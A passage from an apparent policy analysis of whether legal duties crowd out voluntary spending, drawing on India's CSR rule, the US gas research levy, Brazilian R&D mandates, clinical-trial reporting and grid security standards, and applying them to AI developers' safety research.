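| Columbia Business School | Earlier high spenders | Before and after only | −67 percent |
| Jain and colleagues | 238 large private-sector firms | First year under the rule and 2018–19 | +56 percent |

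Every figure for a broad group of firms is positive, and all the negative figures are for firms that already gave more than 2 percent. The sources therefore agree on the facts much more than their headlines suggest.

The 82 percent overstates the law's effect. Spending that grew by 7 percent a year would rise by 40 percent over five years without any law, and more complete reporting would add to the recorded increase. Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Social Responsibility is not a Zero-Sum Game* reports growth of 85 percent, from $1.43 billion in 2014 to $2.67 billion in 2019. If its 2014 figure is for the financial year that began that April, the 85 percent measures growth under the rule and misses the initial jump. Dharmapala and Khanna's comparison with firms outside the rule is better evidence that the law raised total spending.

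This fits the experiments in which a floor near or above the average contribution raised total contributions. The large firms in Dharmapala and Khanna's sample had spent an average of 1.15 percent of profit, so India's 2 percent floor was well above what most of them gave.

### Firms that went beyond 2 percent

Jain and colleagues followed 238 large private-sector firms that the rule covered in every year from 2014–15 to 2018–19. The share of firms spending more than 2 percent of profit rose from 13 to 33 percent, and the share spending less than 1.5 percent fell from 51 to 21 percent. They conclude that firms embraced the rule and went beyond it, contrary to the studies that found high spenders cutting back.

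The two findings are compatible because Jain and colleagues' data start in the rule's first year, so they can't measure how firms initially adjusted to it. The researchers tried to collect earlier figures but found that only three of the 100 largest private-sector firms had reported their CSR spending in full. A firm that cut its giving from 4 to 2 percent of profit when the rule took effect, and then raised it to 2.1 percent, would appear in their data as having gone beyond compliance.

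It is also unclear how much of the spending above 2 percent was generosity. Some firms may have aimed slightly high to avoid falling short by accident. Others had missed the target in the first year and promised to make up the shortfall later, so part of the excess may be late payment of what they already owed. Even so, the legal minimum did not become a ceiling for every firm.

Political expectations may have affected how much firms gave. Jain and colleagues found in their main analysis that firms with an office in or near Delhi were more likely to cut their CSR spending below its first-year level. They interpret this as well-connected firms scaling back while waiting to see whether the government would repeal the rule. The result was not significant when they measured spending as a share of profit, so it is only suggestive.

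### What the money paid for

Dharmapala and Khanna's data allow a partial check on whether firms relabelled existing donations as CSR, because the accounts list donations separately from social and environmental spending. If firms had only relabelled donations, the increase should have disappeared when the two were added together, but the results were similar. This check doesn't detect ordinary business costs presented as CSR. Fewer firms also advertised, which suggests that some of the new money came from other efforts to win goodwill.

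The conference paper *Beyond disclosure* compares ratings of Indian firms' environmental and social performance with those of similar firms abroad, from four years before the rule to four years after. Indian firms' ratings improved more, on measures of outcomes as well as of policies and targets. Nearly 95 percent of the Indian firms had spent less than 2 percent of profit before the rule. Of these, 87 percent raised their spending, but only 29 percent reached 2 percent.

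The improvement was much smaller at firms that sent CSR money to political recipients or to family trusts, whose use of it is hard to trace. Ratings rose strongly only at firms whose CSR committees had independent and expert members. But firms chose their own recipients and committee members, so firms that cared about results may have chosen well and also improved for other reasons. Raters may also have given firms credit for being more open about work they had always done.

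The rule seems to have improved firms' conduct beyond the spending it requires. *The Unintended Consequences of Mandatory CSR Regulations* reports that covered firms raised their CSR spending and also reduced socially irresponsible conduct, relative to firms outside the rule. The reduction was larger at firms with a strong moral identity. This is the opposite of the reactance that some vaccine studies found.

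### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

A few firms supplied most of the voluntary money in India, and the same may be true of shared AI safety research. The total can then depend on what those few firms decide. If the ten high spenders in India had halved their giving, the drop would have offset nearly all of what the other 45 firms added.

Reputation is also a motive for both Indian CSR and AI safety spending, but the audiences differ. A shopper may not know whether a firm gave 2 or 4 percent of its profit to charity. Researchers choosing an employer can read a developer's safety papers and judge their quality. Differences in quality would still be visible if a law made every developer spend the same share on safety, so good research might keep more of its signalling value than Indian CSR did. That value would fall if developers reported only the percentage they spent, and recognition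 for work above the minimum could help preserve it.

Indian firms had less reason to free ride on one another than a small group of AI developers would. A school that one company builds does little for its competitors, and no single company's giving changes the total supply of education enough for others to cut back. Among a few AI developers, a duty could directly displace voluntary spending, as in the neutrality theorem, in addition to any effect from lost signalling value. The Indian figures may therefore understate how much a duty would crowd out voluntary spending on AI safety.

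Qualifying spending was also easier to define in India than it would be for AI safety. India's rule excludes spending in the normal course of business, and a clinic is clearly not part of a cement company's business. Making models reliable is part of an AI developer's business, so the same exclusion would disqualify much useful safety work. Without the exclusion, though, developers could count work they would have done anyway.

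Finally, a duty based on profit would work poorly for companies that invest heavily before they earn anything. Section 135 exempts loss-making firms, so under a similar rule a developer could spend billions on training models, report a loss and owe nothing. Becker's proposal avoids this by basing the duty on a share of research, though that gives developers a reason to dispute what counts as research.

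## Compulsory levies and membership for shared research and standards

Under India's rule, each firm chooses its own projects and can take credit for them. Firms that pay a levy into a common fund can do neither, because the fund's managers choose what to support and every payer has an equal claim to the results. US natural gas companies paid for shared research voluntarily until the late 1970s, then through a compulsory charge on interstate gas until 2004, and after that mostly by choice. Researchers can use the companies' records to compare funding before, during and after the levy.

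### Gas research before the levy

Gas companies had cooperated on research for half a century before anyone compelled them to. The industry set up laboratories for gas appliances in 1925, a research institute in Chicago began work on coal gasification and combustion in 1941, and a pipeline research group followed in 1952. Edelstein (2017), in *History of U.S. Natural Gas R&D*, notes that these efforts were not coordinated with one another.

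They were also small. In 1976 the industry's trade association put a little over $8 million of its own money into its utility research programme, and contractors, government agencies and other partners added about $6 million, according to the American Gas Association's *Research and development, 1976*. Individual companies also did their own research.

By then the country was short of gas, and some pipelines were cutting off customers. The federal regulator of interstate pipelines, now called the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), thought the industry's research was too scattered to help. It offered to approve the whole programme of a joint research body in advance, so that companies contributing to it could be sure of recovering the money from their customers. The industry responded by forming the Gas Research Institute in 1976. FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration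 Funding* (1997), a proposed rule that recounts this history, explains that the institute planned a programme and paid laboratories and universities to do all the research. It concentrated on work whose benefits no single company could capture.

### A levy that cost its payers nothing

From 1978 to 1992, pipelines that belonged to the institute added the same small charge to every unit of gas they carried. *Watching Washington Funding for Gas Research* (Crow, 1992) reported that the 1992 charge was 1.51 cents per thousand cubic feet and supported a budget of $200 million. Adjusted for inflation, that budget was about ten times what the trade association had spent on its programme in 1976.

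Membership was formally voluntary, and most major pipelines joined. For years they had little reason not to, because FERC set the maximum price they could charge and added the research charge on top. Customers of member pipelines had to pay this charge, which funded the institute without reducing the pipelines' own revenue.

The levy was so large that funding for shared research would have grown many times over even if the levy had ended the trade association's earlier programme entirely.

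Some voluntary funding continued alongside the levy. In 1985 the older Chicago institute began a programme in which companies could choose to fund medium- and long-term technology, and about 70 took part over the years, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Newly combined GTI coping with US natural gas industry R&D challenges*. The number of companies doesn't show how much they paid, but the compulsory charge clearly did not stop all companies from contributing voluntarily.

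There are also signs of crowding out. Individual pipelines could ask FERC for advance approval to recover the cost of their own research, but by 1997 they had stopped asking, and nearly all the applications came from the institute. Companies may have left research to the institute, or they may just have found it easier to include research costs in their general requests for higher prices, which they could still do.

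### Why pipelines tried to leave

The arrangement depended on pipelines being able to charge the full regulated price. In the late 1980s, competition forced many of them to offer discounts, but each member still owed the institute a fixed sum every year, even if it had not collected that much from customers.

Suppose a pipeline company owes a levy of $3 million a year and expects to recover it by charging customers 1.5 cents on each of 200 million units of gas. If it has to waive the charge on half of those units to keep its customers, it collects only $1.5 million, and its shareholders pay the rest. Shareholders pay more of the levy as the company faces more competition.

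In 1991 FERC let United Gas Pipeline drop the charge so it could compete with pipelines operating within a single state. ANR Pipeline asked for the same treatment early the next year, saying that it applauded the research but could no longer afford to fund it. Both resigned from the institute effective January 1993, and others threatened to follow. Crow also reported that Ronald Kuehn, who chaired the pipelines' trade association, said some members doubted whether the institute was spending its money efficiently.

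The institute first proposed to bill local gas utilities separately for the charge, which it expected to raise about $190 million a year. ANR agreed to come back on those terms, the Oil & Gas Journal reported. But the settlement that FERC approved in 1993 instead let pipelines discount the research charge before any other part of their price and pay the institute only what they had collected.

This protected shareholders at the expense of research. Suppose a pipeline may charge 30 cents for a shipment plus 1.5 cents for the institute. If it cuts the total to 30 cents to keep a customer, it keeps all 30 and sends the institute nothing, so the first 1.5 cents of every discount costs the pipeline nothing. Customers with other options could avoid the charge, but the rest still paid it.

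By 1997 FERC considered the institute's funding less stable and less broadly based than it had ever been. The institute then had about $90 million of projects in areas such as safety, the environment and basic research, and estimated its more commercial work at $45 million to $70 million. Together these figures imply a budget of $135 million to $160 million, a fifth to a third below the 1992 figure before adjusting for inflation.

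Large industrial gas users had challenged the levy on different grounds, objecting to its use for research on gas appliances and other equipment. In 1989 a federal court told FERC to check whether the research would, within a reasonable time, benefit the customers who were paying for it. That is a fair demand from people who have no choice about paying, but it makes a levy harder to use for speculative research, which might take decades to produce benefits and might then help different customers.

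### How the industry chose to end the levy

FERC itself responded in 1997 by making the levy harder to avoid. Research with widely spread benefits would be funded by a charge on all gas carried by interstate pipelines, with no discounts and no exemption for pipelines that left the institute. Companies that wanted more specialised research could pay for it voluntarily.

William Hogan, a professor who sat on the institute's board but spoke for himself, warned FERC that if funding were voluntary, companies would free ride until nobody paid for the research. FERC agreed that voluntary funding would not sustain the benefits the public had been receiving.

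The industry was divided. The Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC asked to solve GRI funding woes* (1997) reported testimony by Jim Dodge, the head of a Rhode Island gas company. Speaking for the gas utilities, he said the institute needed either a compulsory charge without discounts or a completely voluntary subscription. He would accept either, but not another temporary extension of the existing scheme, which fell between the two.

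In the spring of 1998, pipelines, gas producers, utilities, industrial customers and consumer advocates agreed on the voluntary option. The charge would decline over seven years and end by December 31, 2004. FERC approved the agreement, which barred signatories from proposing another federal charge for the institute after that date.

The institute merged with the older Chicago body in 2000 to form the Gas Technology Institute. Four years later, with the charge about to expire, the new organisation asked FERC for another that would raise $48 million a year for five years. The gas utilities' association, which estimated the cost at 67 cents a year per household, supported the request. So did the US Department of Transportation, which warned that pipelines were ageing while industry spending on pipeline safety research was falling. Oil and gas producers and industrial gas users opposed it, according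 to *GTI debates* (Lorenzetti, 2004).

The charge was tiny for a household but not for a factory. At the proposed rate of 0.56 cents per unit, a fertiliser plant that used 10 million units a year would have paid $56,000, partly for research on equipment it would never buy. Producers complained that the institute had neglected exploration and production, which mattered most to them.

FERC's *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004) rejected the request, mainly on the legal ground that the new organisation was bound by the promise its predecessor had made in 1998. FERC also argued that if the research would attract too little voluntary money, this was a reason not to make the industry and its customers pay for it.

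That argument reverses what FERC had accepted from Hogan seven years earlier, and it is weak on its own. None of the four developers in the earlier example would fund the $10 million programme alone, but each would gain if all four paid a $2.5 million levy. A failure to raise money voluntarily therefore doesn't show that the research is worth less than it costs.

Opposition to the levy is better evidence, and FERC cited it too. A company that valued the research but hoped others would fund it should welcome a rule that makes everyone pay. Many of the gas companies and customers who would have paid this levy fought it, which suggests that the research was worth less to them than their share of the cost. But a company can also free ride on taxpayers, which gives it good reason to oppose a levy even if it wants the research. The opponents said that private money and federal grants were already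 paying for useful research, and a bill before Congress set aside $42 million for gas research in 2005.

### How much voluntary money came back

Supporters of the 1998 agreement expected voluntary funding to replace the charge, and the institute began looking for it at once. It asked local gas utilities to get their state regulators' permission to keep collecting the part of the charge that the federal government was phasing out. Customers' bills would stay the same, and the money would still go to research.

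By 2000 this had brought in eight states and about $5 million, while the charge was falling steeply. Edelstein puts the charge's total yield from 1998 to 2004 at $644 million, of which about $250 million came in the last four years. The charge therefore raised an average of about $130 million a year from 1998 to 2000, compared with $70 million in 2001.

| Year | How the money was raised | Shared gas research, $ million a year |
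|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Voluntarily, through the trade association | 8, plus 6 from partners |
| 1992 | Uniform charge | 200 |
| 1997 | Charge that pipelines could discount | 135–160 |
| 2001 | Charge being phased out | 70 |
| 2002–2004 | Charge being phased out | 60 |
| 2017 | Utilities' choice, with state approval | About 15 |

The 2017 figure comes from Edelstein and covers only what the Gas Technology Institute received through the state programmes. It is a quarter of what the federal charge raised in its final years and less than a tenth of the 1992 budget. The fall is larger after adjusting for inflation. The trade association's 1976 spending of $8 million was worth about $34 million in 2017 dollars, so collective funding through this one channel seems to have ended below where it started.

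These figures leave out any money utilities sent to other research organisations, and the research many companies do on their own. FERC also noted in 2004 that the institute was already obtaining about $42 million a year for research, and took this as a sign that it could manage without a levy. But some of that money may have come from government contracts, which the institute had always sought. The order mentions $17 million from local utilities, without giving the period, and commitments of only $2 million to $3 million a year from pipeline sources.

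Utilities could choose whether to take part, but once a state regulator had approved the charge, the utility's customers had to pay it. California went further in 2000, when its legislature required a charge on gas used in the state. The charge helps to pay for gas research, according to the California Energy Commission (2026), so a compulsory state charge replaced part of the federal levy.

The utilities joined slowly. Edelstein (2006), in *Direct Testimony of Ronald Edelstein*, told Missouri's regulator that 21 states were taking part, though his list names New York twice. He was responsible for the institute's dealings with state regulators, so he had good reason to present the programme as a success. By 2017 the number had reached 30, which left 20 states out 13 years after the federal charge ended.

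Very little voluntary funding returned when the levy ended. Much more should have returned if the levy had mainly displaced it, so most of the money the levy raised seems to have been additional, at least judging by what companies were willing to give after 2004. This doesn't show whether they would have been equally unwilling in the 1980s, because the industry had changed since then.

### Electric utilities paid without a levy

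The electricity industry, by comparison, funded shared research on a large scale without any federal charge. In the early 1970s, Congress was considering a federal research agency funded by a tax on electricity bills. The utilities made a counterproposal and set up their own non-profit, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), as the National Academies recount. It had 497 members in 1984, all contributing voluntarily, according to its annual report (EPRI, 1984).

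Electric utilities at that time were mostly regulated monopolies. They could add research costs to customers' bills without losing business, if their regulators accepted those costs as legitimate. Gas pipelines were in a similar position until the late 1980s. Without the levy, the pipelines might well have supported a voluntary body. If so, the levy displaced more voluntary funding in its early years than the small recovery after 2004 implies.

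Voluntary funding also fell when competition came to the electricity industry. In *Electric Utility Restructuring*, GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that electric utilities cut their research spending by about 33 percent between 1993 and 1996, to $476 million. They were cutting costs because they expected more competition. State research programmes also shrank, partly because the utilities contributed less to them.

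The decline is close to the fall in the gas institute's budget between 1992 and 1997, although the electricity figure covers all of the utilities' research and the gas figure covers only one common body. Competition therefore seems to have hurt shared research whether the money came from members or from a levy that companies could discount. Ending the gas charge was only one reason that funding fell, but the charge might have sustained funding if it had stayed in place.

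AI developers are more like the pipelines after competition arrived. They compete for customers, and no regulator guarantees that they can recover what they spend on shared safety research. Unless they have other reasons to contribute, the gas industry's experience after 2004 is probably a better guide to what they would give voluntarily than its experience in the 1980s. Pipelines also wanted to drop the levy because they were losing business to intrastate pipelines and other energy sources that didn't carry it. A levy on frontier developers in one country could meet the same resistance if their foreign competitors were exempt.

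### Who chooses the research

The source of the money also affected how it was spent. In the institute's first years, when the country feared it was running out of gas, 57 percent of the budget went to finding new supplies. By the mid-1980s, about half went to furnaces, boilers and other equipment that uses gas. In the 2004 proposal, most of the money was for pipelines and local distribution networks.

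| Share of budget, percent | Supply | Equipment that uses gas | Pipelines and distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 57 | 27 | 5 |
| Mid-1990s | About 33 | About 50 | 15–25 |
| 2004 proposal | 15 | 15 | 63 |

By 2004 the institute needed allies to keep its charge, and its strongest supporters were local gas utilities. The largest share of the proposed budget, about 40 percent, was for distribution, which is the utilities' business. Producers, who would have received 15 percent, opposed the plan. The managers of a compulsory fund still have to please contributors if those contributors can lobby to abolish it.

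Voluntary funding gave the payers still more control, because each utility could pick its own projects under the state programmes. Edelstein's 2006 testimony lists 14 projects that the institute was planning for the utility Atmos Energy. Ten concerned Atmos's own operations, such as finding buried plastic pipes, detecting leaks from a moving vehicle and cutting through pavement with less noise and damage. The other four dealt with equipment and technical codes. Many of the operational projects would make gas networks safer, but they would also save Atmos money.

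The institute's chief executive, John Riordan, had predicted this in 2001, when he told the Oil & Gas Journal that individual companies would prefer applied research that solved a near-term problem, while government agencies were more likely to take a longer view. Competition was already shifting research toward the near term before the levy ended. The electricity and gas industries together cut their basic research by two thirds between 1995 and 1996, according to *Research Support for the Power Industry* in Issues in Science and Technology.

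The greatest benefits may have come from research that no utility would have chosen. Between 1978 and 2013, the institute and its successor spent $577 million on research into gas from coal seams, shale and other difficult sources. In 1991 the institute helped fund the first horizontal well that Mitchell Energy drilled in the Barnett shale in Texas. By 2016 shale supplied 48 percent of US gas production, and Edelstein estimates that this saves consumers $50 billion a year.

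The research was only partly responsible, because the federal government also paid for early work on shale, a tax credit encouraged drilling, and companies made their own discoveries. The article *How the Gas Research Institute (GRI) Helped Transform the US Natural Gas Industry* reports that the institute's programme had produced 132 commercial products, processes or techniques and benefits of at least seven times its cost. But it estimates those benefits at between $11 billion and $132 billion, a range so wide that it is hard to say how much the country lost when funding fell.

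Some of the work that voluntary funders would overlook is directly about safety. In the 1980s, manufacturers began selling more efficient gas furnaces, and some of these furnaces and their exhaust pipes corroded. The manufacturer was responsible for the furnace, an installer for the exhaust pipe and the utility for the gas supply. Each part could be safe by itself but fail when combined with the others. The institute designed better heat exchangers and wrote guidelines for installing exhaust pipes, which became part of the national code for gas equipment.

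Edelstein argued that no private company would have done this work because the problem fell between sectors. He was asking for money at the time, but the argument is plausible. A similar gap could appear in AI if one company trains a model, another builds an agent on it and a third gives that agent access to its systems. None of them would have a strong reason to pay for research to prevent a fault that arises only from the combination.

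### Safety rules that created demand for shared tools

A conduct duty can make shared research worth funding. After several serious pipeline accidents, the federal government began requiring companies to assess the condition of their high-pressure gas lines. Operators usually do this by sending an inspection device through the pipe. Many lines owned by local utilities had sharp bends, valves and changes of diameter that no existing device could get through.

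Each of these utilities would soon need a way to inspect such lines, but none had much to gain from developing one alone. The shared programme offered to Atmos in 2006 therefore included two competing designs for a robot that could travel through the lines. It also covered methods for detecting leaks and judging how long old plastic pipes would last.

Edelstein's 2017 history describes a shared project that lets operators measure a pipe's strength without digging out a sample or shutting down the line. The project was meant to support a federal inspection process that regulators were still preparing. Another project gave operators an alternative to the usual pressure test, which requires taking the line out of service and filling it with water. Utilities paid for both projects through a research group, set up in 2003, that they could choose whether to join.

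Such a rule changes how much shared research is worth to each firm. Suppose 20 utilities must each spend $1 million on inspections, and a new tool that costs $4 million to develop would cut this to $0.6 million. Each utility would save $0.4 million, so none would develop the tool alone, but all 20 together would save $8 million. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $0.2 million to save $0.4 million. Without the inspection rule, the tool might be worth nothing to them.

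The utilities can still free ride on one another, since each would save even more if only the other 19 paid. But each gains more from joining than it pays, and a research group can give its members early access or a say in the design. A utility that stays out also risks getting a tool that doesn't fit its pipes.

The benefit is limited to research that makes compliance cheaper. Edelstein told the Missouri regulator that furnace makers had no incentive to exceed the legal minimum efficiency, then 78 percent, even though some furnaces on sale were more than 90 percent efficient. Similarly, a law requiring AI developers to test their models for a list of dangerous capabilities would give them good reason to share the cost of those tests, but little new reason to study dangers that weren't on the list.

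### What persuaded companies to pay by choice

Companies contributed most readily when someone else paid. This was true of electric utilities in the 1970s and 1980s and of local gas utilities after 2004, which could add research costs to the bills of customers who could not switch suppliers. Interstate pipelines could also ask FERC to let them recover research costs through their prices. But a company that has to offer discounts may be unable to collect a charge its regulator has approved, which may explain why pipelines had committed so much less by 2004 than local utilities had paid.

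Control over projects also mattered. The institute's first attempt at letting utilities choose individual projects failed because it had to negotiate separate terms for each one. The two research groups it set up in 2003 and 2004 did better. They used standard terms, so members could still choose their projects but no longer had to bargain for months before joining. Some of what looks like unwillingness to share costs may therefore be due to the difficulty of arranging it.

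Contributors were also more willing to give when their money attracted other money. The 2004 group, which works on equipment that uses gas, obtained $4.50 from other sources for every dollar from the gas industry. Government programmes often require a private contribution before they pay their share, so a company's contribution can determine whether a project happens. Public money then encourages private contributions rather than crowding them out, but only if the government would withhold its money otherwise.

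The electric utilities also wanted to avoid a tax. They created their own research body when Congress seemed ready to create one for them, and a voluntary programme let them keep control of it. The gas industry faced no such threat after 1998 because the parties had promised not to seek another federal charge. A company that stopped contributing could be fairly sure that nothing worse would follow, much like the parents in Haifa once they knew the fine for being late.

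The prospect of a levy can also discourage voluntary contributions. FERC observed in 2004 that pipelines had filed no requests to recover their own research costs while another compulsory charge was still possible, and it thought this understandable. A pipeline had little reason to volunteer for something that a levy might soon pay for. The electric utilities could expect a good voluntary programme to prevent the tax, but no single pipeline's research spending would have determined whether the charge continued.

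## How firms under a duty redirect their safety effort

A duty can increase total safety work and still leave the public worse off if the extra work replaces something more valuable. A firm may move staff from work that doesn't count toward the duty to work that does. A firm may also cut its own safety work because the law obliges another firm to make up the difference.

### Measured and unmeasured work

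In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when an employer can measure some parts of a job but not others. A school can measure test scores more easily than curiosity. If it pays teachers by test scores, and preparing for tests takes time from other teaching, pupils may score higher but become less curious.

A developer's safety team faces a similar choice, since it can write the reports that a law requires or do open-ended research and publish it. Suppose each unit of either kind of work is worth 6 to the developer, and r units of reports and o units of research cost ½r² + ½o² + ½ro in total. The last term is there because both kinds of work need the same people, so research costs more when the team is busy with reports. One more unit of research costs o + ½r, and the developer adds research until this equals 6, so o = 6 − ½r. Without a duty,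 the developer chooses the amount of reports in the same way and does 4 units of each.

If a law requires a firm to raise its reports from 4 units to 6, its research falls from 4 units to 3. Its total work rises from 8 units to 9, so the firm could truthfully claim to do more safety work than before. But the public loses if it values one unit of research more than two units of reports.

The result depends on the last term in the cost. If the firm hires compliance lawyers who would never have done research, that term is close to zero and research stays the same. The term could even be negative, in which case the duty would increase research, because writing a report may turn up a problem that researchers then want to study. At the other extreme, if the firm can't hire anyone in the short run, every person it moves to writing reports is one fewer doing research.

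Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to reward measured work weakly, or not at all, if strong rewards would pull effort away from important work it can't measure. They also found reasons to give measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. For AI safety, that would mean having some people fill in compliance documents and others do research, though the researchers often know best what the documents should contain.

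The model can't show how large these effects are. Three existing duties give some idea, although none of them concerns AI.

### Research spending in Brazil

Since 2000, Brazil has required electric utilities to spend 1 percent of net operating revenue on research and development, unless they generate power only from renewable sources or cogeneration, according to the International Energy Agency's summary, *PROPDI*. Oil companies have a similar obligation in their production contracts, which the industry association IBP (2024) puts at 1 percent of gross revenue. Rules on oil research go back to 1998.

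Both obligations are measured by spending, which is easy to check. The 32 electricity distributors in one sample met their requirement to spend 0.5 percent of net revenue on research, and state-owned distributors generally spent a larger share than private ones.

However, setting money aside for research doesn't guarantee that the research happens. A company can comply this way and still take years to find a project. In 2021, Brazil's Law 14,120 moved part of the research money that electricity companies had not committed to projects into an account that helps hold down electricity prices.

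There is also some evidence of how investors valued the research. *R&D Expenses Disclosure, Regulatory Enforcement in Electricity Sector and Accounting Value-Relevance* examined 440 listed Brazilian companies from 2011 to 2015 and found that regulation of the electricity sector can lower the value investors place on disclosed research spending. Investors may have expected compulsory research to be less useful. But when a formula sets the amount, investors can also learn little about a company's prospects from its spending, so the same result could appear even if the research was excellent.

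More encouragingly, *Research and Development and Investments in Renewable Energy* reports that higher research spending went with more investment in renewable energy at 13 Brazilian power generators between 2017 and 2020. With so few companies, this may only mean that those already expanding spent more on both.

Neither study compares the research with what the same companies would have done without the law, so the amount of relabelling is unknown. The oil regulator, ANP, has tried to control what companies count as research. Its earlier rules covered project authorisation, compliance inspections, and accounting and financial audits. An audit can catch a company that relabels ordinary equipment spending as research, in the way that some Indian firms may have relabelled existing spending as social projects. It is much less useful for detecting genuine research that the company had already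 planned.

The IEA reports that a revision of the electricity rules added measures of impact and extended the rules to innovations closer to market. The new measures could discourage projects that exist only to use up the budget. But companies have more reason to pay for work close to market without a law, so the wider scope probably lowers additionality, the part of the spending that the law causes.

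Letting companies choose their own projects still had an advantage over public research funds. Guedes (2010) found that the Brazilian government chronically withheld money meant for those funds. She regarded the electricity companies' direct spending as an important advance, partly because they knew most about the technical bottlenecks in their sector. Letting firms direct research therefore makes sense for problems they want to solve, but it doesn't help with problems that mainly affect other people.

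### Clinical-trial results

A 2007 US law required the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post summary results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the main data. Posted results are a shared good because they can help other researchers avoid a dangerous dose or a treatment that doesn't work.

Compliance was poor for years. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) examined about 13,000 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and probably fell under the law. Only 13 percent reported results within a year of ending. Clearer rules took effect in 2017. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) later found that 41 percent of 4,209 trials had reported on time and 64 percent had reported either on time or late.

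The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but when DeVito and colleagues published their study the government had not fined anyone. The design of the duty alone therefore can't explain the missing reports. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials complied much more often than those with few. Large sponsors can afford staff who specialise in reporting, which fits Holmström and Milgrom's argument for separating the tasks.

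The reports that did appear were often more complete than voluntary ones. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov and Published in Journals* (Riveros et al., 2013) compared 202 trials whose results appeared in both places. The website gave complete information on harmful side effects for 73 percent of the trials, and the journal articles for 45 percent. For serious side effects, the figures were 99 and 63 percent.

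This is evidence that compulsory work is not always a formality. The website requires specific figures in a fixed format, while an article can omit a table of side effects to make room for the main finding. When a regulator can specify the information that users need, the public wants more effort on the measured task. A form works less well for open-ended research, because nobody knows in advance which headings a discovery will need.

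It is harder to tell whether the duty drew effort away from journal articles. Riveros and colleagues sampled 600 trials with posted results and found that about half had no article. Some sponsors may have decided that posting was enough, but sponsors had also left many trials unpublished before the law existed. Without the law, the public might have learned nothing from the trials that had no article.

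The rules also let sponsors delay posting results for products that regulators haven't yet approved. The delay protects commercial secrets but keeps information from competitors while they are testing similar products, when a warning would be most useful.

### Security standards for the power grid

US power companies must follow cybersecurity standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body. FERC, the federal agency that regulated the gas research levy, approved the first of these standards in 2008.

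The early standards let each company decide which of its facilities were critical, and most of the requirements applied only to those. In April 2009, Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry that only 31 percent of the companies that answered a NERC survey had identified even one critical asset. Among companies that owned or operated power stations, the figure was 29 percent. Some of the companies that identified none were probably too small to matter to the wider grid, but Assante was concerned enough to ask the industry to look again.

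The standards also exempted most equipment that outsiders couldn't reach through a modern network or a dial-up line. A company could therefore reduce its obligations by disconnecting equipment, which might protect the equipment from remote attack but make it harder to monitor. It could also give up a power station's ability to restart without outside electricity. That ability was one of the grounds for considering a station critical, but the grid needs it after a blackout. Anderson and Fuloria reported in *Security Economics and Critical National Infrastructure* that companies were gaming the US rules in ways that reduced overall dependability.

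Later standards replaced companies' judgement with fixed criteria. For example, stricter requirements apply to control systems that could disrupt at least 1,500 megawatts of generation at one site. An owner can avoid these requirements by dividing the controls of a large power station so that no single system reaches the threshold. In this case avoidance may be useful, because an attacker who gets into one system can then do less damage.

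*Electric Grid Vulnerability* (2013) provides the most direct comparison of compulsory and voluntary work. Two members of Congress, Edward Markey and Henry Waxman, surveyed more than 100 utilities and reported how many had adopted NERC's measures against Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. NERC required some of these measures and only recommended others.

| Type of utility | Adopted the mandatory measures, percent | Adopted the voluntary measures, percent |
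|---|---|---|
| Owned by investors | 91 | 21 |
| Owned by cities or cooperatives | 83 | 44 |
| Federal | 80 | 62.5 |

The investor-owned utilities had the best record on the mandatory measures and the worst on the voluntary ones. Compliance may have taken staff away from other security work, or these utilities may have been less willing to pay for anything optional. The survey has no figures from before the standards that would help distinguish the two explanations. Its data are also self-reported, and the utilities may have dealt with the same threat in other ways.

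Drawing on a panel of experts, the federal audit agency GAO similarly reported in *Electricity Grid Modernization* (2011) that utilities were focusing on compliance instead of comprehensive security. This is still expert opinion rather than a measurement of displaced work, but it is close to what the multitask model implies for a duty that covers only part of a job.

### A duty on one firm in a supply chain

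Redirection between firms needs a different model, because a firm can respond to a duty that doesn't apply to it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied a general-purpose developer that builds an AI model and a specialist that adapts it, perhaps for hospitals. The developer first raises the AI model's safety from zero, and the specialist can then raise it further.

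In the simplest version, each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and the product earns revenue equal to its final level of safety. If the two firms split revenue equally, each receives half a unit of revenue for every unit of safety it adds. A firm's marginal cost is twice the safety it has added, so each firm stops at 0.25, where marginal cost reaches 0.50. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm earns a profit of 0.1875.

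Suppose the law then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, a level it already exceeds. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist must now add all 0.49 itself. Its half of the revenue is 0.245 and its cost is about 0.240, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The developer also receives 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than its original profit of 0.1875. It therefore stops investing, and final safety falls to 0.49.

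The fall is small because the floor is close to the original level. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers final safety to the floor itself. A floor of 0.38 would therefore do much more harm than one of 0.49. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by withdrawing, so nothing changes. The table gives results calculated from Laufer and colleagues' formulas with the equal split held fixed.

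| Floor | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 on the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
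| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In Laufer and colleagues' example, once the firms know about the floor of 0.49, they agree on a new split that gives the developer about 88 percent of the revenue. The developer then invests 0.245, and final safety is still 0.49.

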